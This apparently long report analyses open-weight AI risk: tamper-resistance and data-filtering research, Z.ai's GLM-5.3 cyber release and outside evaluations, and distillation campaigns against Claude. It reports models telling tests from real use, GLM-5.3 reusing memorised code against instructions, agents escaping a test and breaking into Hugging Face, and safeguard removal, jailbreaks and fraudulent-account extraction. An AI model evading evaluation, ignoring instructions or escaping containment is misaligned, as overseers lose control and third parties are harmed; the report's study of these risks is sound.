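There is a good argument for considering which models are already available. If an equally capable model is already on Hugging Face, withholding a new one protects almost nobody and denies people the benefits of open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) lists these benefits, including safety research that requires access to a model's internals and the ability to process sensitive data without sending it to another company.

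Each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on some test of dangerous ability, and novices begin to get real help from models that score 60. Every developer publishes a model only if it scores at most four points above the best one available (roughly SecureBio's gap between the gpt-oss copy and DeepSeek R1). The first developer publishes at 44, so the next can publish at 48, and the ones after that at 52, 56 and 60. The fifth release reaches the danger level even though every developer has followed the rule.

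No one can bring the baseline back down, because the earlier models remain in circulation. A ceiling that doesn't depend on other releases would help. If the developers agreed never to publish above 55, the fourth release would fail, leaving some room for attackers to improve the third. But a ceiling works only if nearly every developer respects it. Once one developer publishes at 60, the others can correctly say that their own models at 60 add nothing.

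Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own method, noting that a series of releases could push open-weight models to High without any single release making a clear jump. They recommended also assessing absolute risk, and expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

Marginal risk is also hard to measure. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, that comparing it requires a shared baseline, which people often struggle to establish. OpenAI's baseline changed within a single round of testing.

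### Why the result is a lower bound

If one of OpenAI's copies had reached High, the company would have learned that the weights were dangerous. The fact that none did is weaker evidence, because it shows only that this team failed with these methods. Machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, in testimony that Zhang quotes, that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. OpenAI likewise described its cyber scores as probable lower bounds on what the model could do.

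The bound seems to have been fairly tight in August 2025. OpenAI had better training methods than nearly any attacker. It also tried several other ways of getting more out of the model, and none raised the cyber results by more than four points. On the test of tacit laboratory knowledge, taking a vote across many runs of the model made no difference.

But Wallace and colleagues also list limitations of their tests. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model basic tools, although other researchers had got better results with more elaborate ones. They also didn't restore the hazardous documents OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

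METR mentions another route to misuse that was outside the review. A biology start-up with far more money than the attacker OpenAI imagined might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the resulting model. Attackers could then build on that model without paying for the retraining.

Zhang wants developers to specify, before they test, the assumed attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. OpenAI was fairly specific about skill and money but set no time horizon, even though somebody who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can keep it for years and apply whatever methods people invent in the meantime.

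Those methods have been improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power on each answer. A person with old weights can use many of these techniques too. The report also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a test before release may miss a dangerous ability. These findings are indirect evidence about gpt-oss. They give reason to expect that the model's true limit is above its 2025 scores, but they don't show how far above.

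For gpt-oss, the error may no longer matter much. Zhang reports that by December 2025 DeepSeek had released an open-weight model, V3.2-Speciale, that outperformed OpenAI's hosted GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. An attacker choosing a model today would probably start with something newer than gpt-oss. The uncertainty is more worrying for whichever open-weight model is strongest at the time.

Such reassuring results will also become harder to get. OpenAI's case was relatively easy because the biology copy still did worse than experts on both protocol tests. In February 2026 Anthropic said that, even after extensive testing, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that ruling out its next threshold might soon become "difficult or impossible". Because Anthropic hosts Opus 4.6, it could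 still put safeguards around the model. A developer that got the same inconclusive result for a model it meant to publish would have to choose between withholding the weights and accepting the risk.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Testing leaves the weights as they are. The main attempt to make the weights themselves safer is to filter hazardous material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute's evidence that this works comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. (The lead author, Kyle O'Brien, is not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.)

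The goal was tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that still work after someone alters the weights. Safeguards added at the end of training have little of it, apparently because they mostly suppress what the model has learned, and a small amount of further training makes that knowledge accessible again. A model never trained on the hazardous material would have to learn it from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words and parts of words). One model saw all the data. For the others, a program searched the documents for telltale terms, such as names of pathogens. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which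 restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

To measure the effect, they asked multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapons-maker would need. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard set of questions, when guessing should score 25%. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tested the models without showing them the choices.

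The filtered models scored much lower on tests of this biology, and no better than chance on one question format. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models with conventional safeguards. In a test more relevant to ordinary users, the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated encyclopedia text. The conventional safeguards quickly stopped working, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge.

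This was more tampering than in any comparable earlier study, but it took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could spend millions of dollars. The experiment therefore shows that filtering makes a cheap attack much harder, but not how well filtering would work against an expensive one.

Filtering also failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another AI model, and the filtered models did well when given a passage that contained each answer. A model can evidently use information it never learned, as long as somebody puts it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. Circuit breaking, a conventional safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped against this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection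 overall. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could have found it too, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact, but less convincing when the hard part is finding many scattered facts and working out how they fit together. OpenAI's results also suggest that the weakness matters in practice, since Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the biology copy's improvement to the browser and the loss of refusals.

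OpenAI had filtered the training data for gpt-oss, removing some hazardous biosecurity material and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues looked for an effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount of biology data. The two models did about equally well on biology tests.

This result does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies tested different things. A model trained on half the biology text may still learn most of the biology, and o4-mini and gpt-oss differ in other ways that could hide an effect of filtering. *Deep Ignorance* filtered much more aggressively and compared models that were otherwise nearly identical, so it is better evidence that filtering can work. But gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times as large as the models in that paper and was trained on trillions of tokens, and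 the paper does not show that its method works at that size.

### What the 2026 papers call unsolved

Casper and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Deep Ignorance*, list 16 open problems in making open-weight models safer. Some follow from the conflicting results on filtering. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how, so other researchers can't work out why one filter succeeded and another didn't. A filter that works in English may miss the same material in other languages. Larger models learn more from each example and may be able to piece together a dangerous ability from individually harmless documents.

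Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best when a developer can remove a whole area of science or engineering. It has done worse at stopping toxic language, which is more a behavior than a body of knowledge, and at removing very narrow scientific topics. Filtering out computer security knowledge would also make a model less useful to the people who fix software, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

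Casper and colleagues think that enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at most make this slow and expensive. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers therefore need better ways to estimate before release how much work an attack would take, and to trace modified copies afterwards.

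They also suggest staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access to the model, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only later. Withdrawing the model still works during the limited-access period, though a careful attacker could wait for the weights.

None of this establishes what test result should stop a release. Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, write that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open weights. They advise developers to set the warning levels in pre-release tests lower than they would for a hosted model, because a hosted model has other safeguards that can reduce the risk. How much lower should depend on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope with the harm.

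## A two-week delay before release: Z.ai's GLM-5.3

Z.ai had to make that kind of judgment in August 2026. On the 14th it announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that it rated close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at identifying software vulnerabilities. It said it would hold the weights back for about two weeks to work on safety, and then it published them. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. (Concordia is not a neutral observer, since its staff wrote the risk framework together with Z.ai's.)

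Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

### More training on the same base model

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion weights. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) put the figure at 700 billion, probably by rounding. The card has no release date, but a copy saved on 6 September showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, so the weights must have been out by then. That fits the end-of-August date Z.ai had promised.

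A model this size won't run on an ordinary laptop, because at one byte per weight it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory. It uses only about 40 billion of its weights for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so it needs less computation than its size suggests. By early September, people had posted 37 compressed versions.

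GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. All of its improvements over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Z.ai had the model attempt long tasks in simulated workspaces, where a separate AI agent first checked that each task was solvable and then scored the attempt. It used many more workspaces, and more varied ones, than it had for GLM-5.2.

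Z.ai wrote on the card that cyber ability had "developed faster than we expected" and put "Emergent Cyber Capabilities" in the title of its launch post. "Emergent" is a little misleading, because Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. DeepLearning.AI infers that Z.ai wanted a model that finds flaws and was surprised by how much better it also became at exploiting them.

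Z.ai's own scores fit that reading. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can confirm known flaws in source code by triggering errors, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, in which a model writes working exploits for known flaws, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, a larger set of exploit-writing tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 in two hours and GLM-5.2 only 29. The CyberGym result got most of the headlines because it slightly beat the 83.8% reported for Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 was still far ahead at writing exploits, with 78% on ExploitBench. noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026) also warns against reading CyberGym scores as a measure of how well a model discovers new flaws. When the benchmark's creators looked for new flaws, manual checks of 759 crashes confirmed nine.

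Testing a model before release can underestimate what it could do after further training. A tester who ran GLM-5.2 through ExploitBench in July would have seen it earn about a quarter of the available points. Within weeks Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3, which earned more than half with the same base model. The July score was therefore a lower bound on what GLM-5.2 could be trained to do, and a much looser one than OpenAI seems to have had for gpt-oss. GLM-5.2 was already on Hugging Face, so in principle anyone with enough money and suitable training tasks could have improved it in the same way. That group includes several AI companies but few criminals.

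### Who could use the model during the delay

Much of the outside testing came before the announcement. Z.ai had worked with researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). They used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities, including some in Android, Windows and macOS, across 269 software projects.

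Z.ai planned to use the two weeks to complete its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. It first gave the model to selected launch partners, in what Axios describes as controlled environments, and said it would widen the group gradually. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired story, reports that developers could also have the model scan their code through a new service called OpenVuln. This was roughly the kind of staged release that Casper and colleagues recommend. Z.ai could still have withheld the weights if a partner had found something alarming.

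While GLM-5.3's weights were still pending, DeepLearning.AI listed the model as already available through Z.ai's API and to subscribers of its coding plan. The same article reported that Z.ai had already published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights, which people had been using under the name Ox Alpha without knowing whose model it was. The delay therefore seems to have covered only the larger model. Anthropic later found that Flash could assemble a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026).

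It is hard to say what the two weeks changed in the model, because the GLM-5.3 card has a long table of benchmark results but nothing about safety tests, safeguards or training a copy for misuse. OpenAI had published a paper on its attempts to make gpt-oss dangerous, with scores that outsiders could criticise.

The delay could also have given software makers time to fix the vulnerabilities the model had found, but two weeks is short for this. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to issue a fix before they publish a flaw. Of the 2,436 vulnerabilities, Z.ai had disclosed 53 by mid-August and was keeping 2,383 under embargo, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Z.ai kept to the usual secrecy about the flaws but then released the model that had found them, presumably before many of the fixes were ready. Somebody who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September wouldn't automatically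 find the same flaws, but could use it to search the same software.

### Which protections could outlast publication

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, trained it to reject malicious tasks, and reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme.

Trained refusals are the only safeguard that goes with the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. The trusted-access programme is the oddest part of the plan, because a company can reserve an ability for verified users only if it hosts the model or publishes a version that lacks the ability. There is no sign that Z.ai published such a version. Outside evaluators who tested the model after its release got exploit-writing scores close to or higher than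 the one Z.ai had announced on 14 August.

The security firm Irregular gave the published model 13 attack scenarios, and the model refused none of them. Le Fil IA reported on 30 September that versions with the protections removed were already circulating online.

Better refusals would probably have made little difference. In July, NIST (2026), the standards agency that includes CAISI, reported that GLM-5.2 might be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that this applied only to attacks through prompts, and that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust. The important decision was whether to publish a model with this ability at all, and another month of work on refusals would have done little to change it.

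### What later tests found

Four organisations outside Z.ai assessed GLM-5.3's hacking ability between September and the end of October. Three of them tested its ability to write exploits, and the ExploitBench results can be compared on one scale.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August | 54% | GLM-5.2: 24%; Mythos 5: 78% |
| CAISI, September | About 61%, best of three tries | Kimi K3: 32% |
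| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | 52%, one try | GLM-5.2: 21%; Claude Opus 4.8: 33% |

CAISI published first, on 17 September, and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. It counted the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese institute gave the model only one, which probably explains part of why CAISI's score was higher. Z.ai's score also combines three sets of results for each task.

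GLM-5.3 was a large step beyond Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI had found in the summer that Kimi K3, at 32%, outperformed GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. American and British government testers also found that Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker can make a program run any code they choose, on any of the 41 tasks. GLM-5.3 later reached it on seven of the 41 in the Japanese tests. OpenAI applied a rule to gpt-oss in biology that a release must not significantly advance what open-weight models can do. Under a similar rule for cyberattacks, GLM-5.3 would surely have failed. Z.ai could have seen this from its own table, which gave Kimi K3 32.2%.

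Anthropic's assessment came on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted in April, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*. The difference could easily be chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In their simulations, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but conceded that it could also help defenders.

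Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells access to hosted models and GLM-5.3 is a much cheaper competitor. On one independent index of general ability, GLM-5.3 scored 60 points at $0.68 per task, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. The comparison of safeguards also favours any company that hosts its models, because classifiers on Anthropic's servers provide part of Claude's protection. But CAISI found much the same about exploit-writing as Anthropic did, and so did Japan's institute, which doesn't sell models.

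GLM-5.3 scored below GLM-5.2 in the Japanese tests until the evaluators changed the test software's settings. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the institute used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and scored each attempt from 0 to 16 by how much control the exploit gained. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80. The evaluators read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that governed how the software handled the model's reasoning and ran both models again. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37.

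An evaluator in a hurry could have published the score of 0.61, which would have been falsely reassuring because it came from an error in the test. The institute caught the error partly because others had already reported that GLM-5.3 was strong, which made a very low score suspicious. A developer testing a new model before release has no such reports. The institute pointed out that even the repaired test gives only a lower bound on the model's capability, because users of an open-weight model can vary the tools and information they give it.

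Irregular's test was closer to a whole attack. In each of its 13 scenarios, the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind hosted models on cyber tasks.

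Some of these numbers may overstate GLM-5.3's abilities. In a separate test, Irregular asked the model to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code it remembered from training, which can reveal what the testers changed. It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular forbade it. The Japanese tests used published flaws, so the model may have seen the fixes or even the exploits. They also ran V8 without the other defences of a real browser, so taking control of V8 in these tests is not the same as breaking into somebody's computer.

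The memory problem weakens the evidence that GLM-5.3 can discover unknown flaws. But many organisations are slow to install updates, and an attacker can exploit a known flaw in their systems whether the model worked out the exploit or remembered it. Cost is no obstacle either, since Japan's institute estimated that running all 41 tasks would cost about $679 in usage fees, or less than $17 each.

### The argument over open weights

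OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, objected on 17 August, three days after the announcement. He wrote that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), the dispute had become one between two chief executives by October. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wanted the United States to build more open models, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted more caution. Huang also has a commercial interest, because people who run their own models need chips.

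People arguing for restraint start from the fact that nobody can revoke access to a downloaded model. Saxe made a version of this argument about the previous model in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe argues that no single hard task limits most of the criminal economy, so a privately run model that helps a little with many tasks could change it more than a highly capable model that only vetted companies can use. In Saxe's account, attackers could direct teams of AI agents through every stage of a break-in.

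Restraint also gives defenders more time. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April, and its partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable model was available to everyone.

The case for openness is also partly about defence. Z.ai wrote that the open world "must also have an open shield", and it promised audits and model access to volunteers who maintain open-source software and could never get into a programme like Anthropic's. In one good example of open models helping defenders, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in the summer and broke into its systems. The guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests for help. A hosted model's safeguards can't always distinguish a defender from an attacker, and a defender may need an answer within hours.

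Other arguments for open models have less to do with security. Researchers and businesses can retrain the models, combine them and run them on their own machines. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thought the clearest argument was that open models prevent a mass concentration of power. The Fable 5 shutdown in June makes this argument more persuasive. For a company in India that runs GLM-5.3 on its own servers, the main attraction is that nobody can withdraw the model, so the company does not have to worry about a letter from the US Commerce Secretary.

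Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco writes that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

The lack of reported harm is fair evidence against predictions of an immediate disaster, but weaker evidence that the model is safe. Investigators can often tell what an intruder did without learning which model, if any, wrote the code, and the developer has no record of what a model does on an attacker's own hardware. Five or six weeks is also a short time for a criminal group to set up a new tool, use it and get caught, and for someone to publish the details. If GLM-5.3 had been causing moderate harm by early October, there might well have been no public reports of it.

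Lambert returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). The post refers to what people had begun to call "Black October", a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that included flaws known as PHP2Shell and others in the software platform GitLab. Lambert described it as the point when AI's cyber risks had started to materialise, but thought the strain on emergency responders looked like a sign that the system was working. A disclosure may mean that an attacker was already using the flaw, or that a defender found it first, perhaps with the help of a model like GLM-5.3. Lambert also mentioned a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and noted that crypto companies were losing money to hackers long before this.

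### Evidence of attacks with open models

There was some evidence of attackers using open tools before GLM-5.3's weights were public. In the week of the announcement, the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that directs a model, and an open-source agent can send its requests to a hosted model, so the attack may not have used open weights. The Japanese institute's report is more specific, mentioning reported cases in which attackers put open-weight models on cloud computers they had hijacked. GLM-5.3's size therefore offers less protection than it might seem to, because a large model needs expensive hardware but attackers may be able to use hardware that someone else pays for.

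None of this is evidence against GLM-5.3 in particular. The attack on Taiwan came before its weights were public, and the news report on the Japanese tests does not name the models on the hijacked computers. Attackers can also choose from several open-weight models.

If cheap open models were found to be causing a rise in ordinary cybercrime, Lambert's observation from early October would look less reassuring and Saxe's argument would look stronger. But it would still be hard to attribute the rise to GLM-5.3 in particular, because many of the attackers could presumably have used Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 instead.

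GLM-5.3 stood out from other open-weight models for its skill at writing difficult exploits. An attack that basic precautions would stop may not need that skill, so a wave of sophisticated attacks that weaker models could not have produced would count most clearly against the release.

Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, so limiting any harm now falls mostly to the people whose software it might be used to attack. Japan's institute suggests they use evaluations like its own to decide what to fix first. When a test shows that an open-weight model can exploit a flaw, a company would check whether it runs the affected software, whether outsiders can reach that software, and whether it has installed the fix. The institute has not yet tested whether this works better than the severity ratings companies already use.

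## Distillation of Claude by rival developers, 2025 to 2026

Z.ai chose when to release GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, but rivals have collected millions of Claude's answers and, according to Anthropic and the US government, trained their own models on them. In distillation, researchers call the model that supplies the training answers the teacher and the model trained on them the student. Anthropic's terms forbid rivals from distilling Claude, and the company doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, where all the developers it has accused are based.

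### Learning from probabilities and learning from answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one, partly at random. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, whose 2015 paper gave distillation its name, trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities at once. Training adjusts the student to make a number called the loss as small as possible. In its simplest form the loss for one step is

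L = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. (Hinton and colleagues also flattened both sets of probabilities, so that unlikely tokens counted for more.)

Suppose the text so far is "The soup needs more" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher | Student at first | Student after some training |
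|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| pepper | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| time | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loss | 0.90 (the minimum) | 1.40 | 0.94 |

The student initially gives "time" far too high a probability. As its predictions approach the teacher's, the loss falls towards 0.90, its value if the two sets of probabilities matched exactly.

This method needs the teacher's probabilities, but Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that hosted models don't expose enough of them through an API. A customer sees only the word the teacher picked. If that word is "salt", training makes "salt" more likely and "pepper" less likely, even though the teacher rated "pepper" quite highly. In one out of ten cases the teacher picks "time", and training then pushes the student further in the wrong direction.

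These errors average out over many answers. The loss for a single word is −log q(w), which is 1.61 for "salt", 1.20 for "pepper" and 0.69 for "time". Weighting each loss by how often the teacher picks that word gives 1.40 again. Training on written answers therefore has the same goal as matching probabilities, but the information is much noisier, which is one reason a distiller wants so many answers.

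A teacher model's reasoning can be more useful to a student model than its answers. Training on 17 × 24 = 408 teaches the student one fact, but including the step 340 + 68 also gives it an example of a method. Current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the companies that host them mostly hide this reasoning. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using jailbreaks to extract hidden reasoning. Google soon stopped showing Gemini's reasoning to users, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects.

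### What Anthropic has reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running large distillation campaigns against Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
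| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision, use of tools and of computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced a substitute for the hidden reasoning. Moonshot later tried something similar. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

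Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies saw some of the same activity on their platforms. Together, this is decent evidence of who collected Claude's answers, but Anthropic could not see what the companies did with them. MiniMax is a partial exception, because Anthropic detected its campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and found that the campaign's timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans.

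The second accusation was against Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Anthropic made it in a letter to the senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that Anthropic called the extraction the largest known attack of its kind on the company. The alleged extraction involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

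That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day for the average account. A programmer who uses Claude heavily could send that many, so a per-account limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have hurt ordinary customers. Anthropic would instead have had to notice that thousands of accounts were making similar requests.

The distillers reach Claude through resellers, whose networks of accounts have no single point of failure. If Anthropic bans one account, the reseller replaces it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

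In September Anthropic expanded the list to seven developers, including Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a digest of a news report, reports that one Alibaba operation aimed at Claude's reasoning involved 151 million exchanges. It also reports that some developers bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and some silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude.

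### The American advisory and its dates

On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA (signals intelligence), CISA (civilian network defense) and the FBI, published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and wrote that the Chinese government probably knew. They also called distillation "the critical core" of how these companies develop AI, a much stronger claim than Anthropic's.

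Some details of the agencies' account can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the period the agencies give. Two other models on the list, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI model, though OpenAI has sold models with similar names.

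A charitable explanation is that the agencies put every version of R1 and V3 under the original names. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and several updates to V3 later that year, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have helped to train a V3 update from the end of 2025. But on that reading, most of the list is not evidence about the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, because only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time to train it.

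The list for Moonshot oddly includes gpt-oss-20b, whose Apache 2.0 licence left Moonshot free to train on its outputs. These mistakes don't disprove the campaigns, several of which Anthropic had described from its own records. But they make it harder to trust the agencies on claims that outsiders can't check, such as what the Chinese government knew.

### China's denials

Chinese officials have consistently rejected the accusations. In April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign organisations were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

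China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July to the accusations about Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the spokesperson said that the Americans had no actual evidence or legal basis. The spokesperson also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut them off from Chinese open models.

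The ministry was making two separate arguments, that distillation is normal and lawful and that the accusation against Moonshot is false. If either is true, the other matters little. The argument about double standards has some force, because American companies do train on the outputs of models they don't own. But it doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic could make even if training on Claude's answers were legal.

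### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 is the most prominent case because Moonshot allegedly copied Fable 5, which was then five weeks old and had been switched off for nearly three of those weeks.

| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
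| 9–12 June | Available | |
| 13–30 June | Suspended | |
| 1–15 July | Available | |
| 16 July | Available | Released to users |
| 27 July | Available | Planned publication of weights |

On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology by distilling Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically on X that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and Moonshot had launched K3 on 15 July, so it must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted the post and outside experts who called the accusation reckless and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

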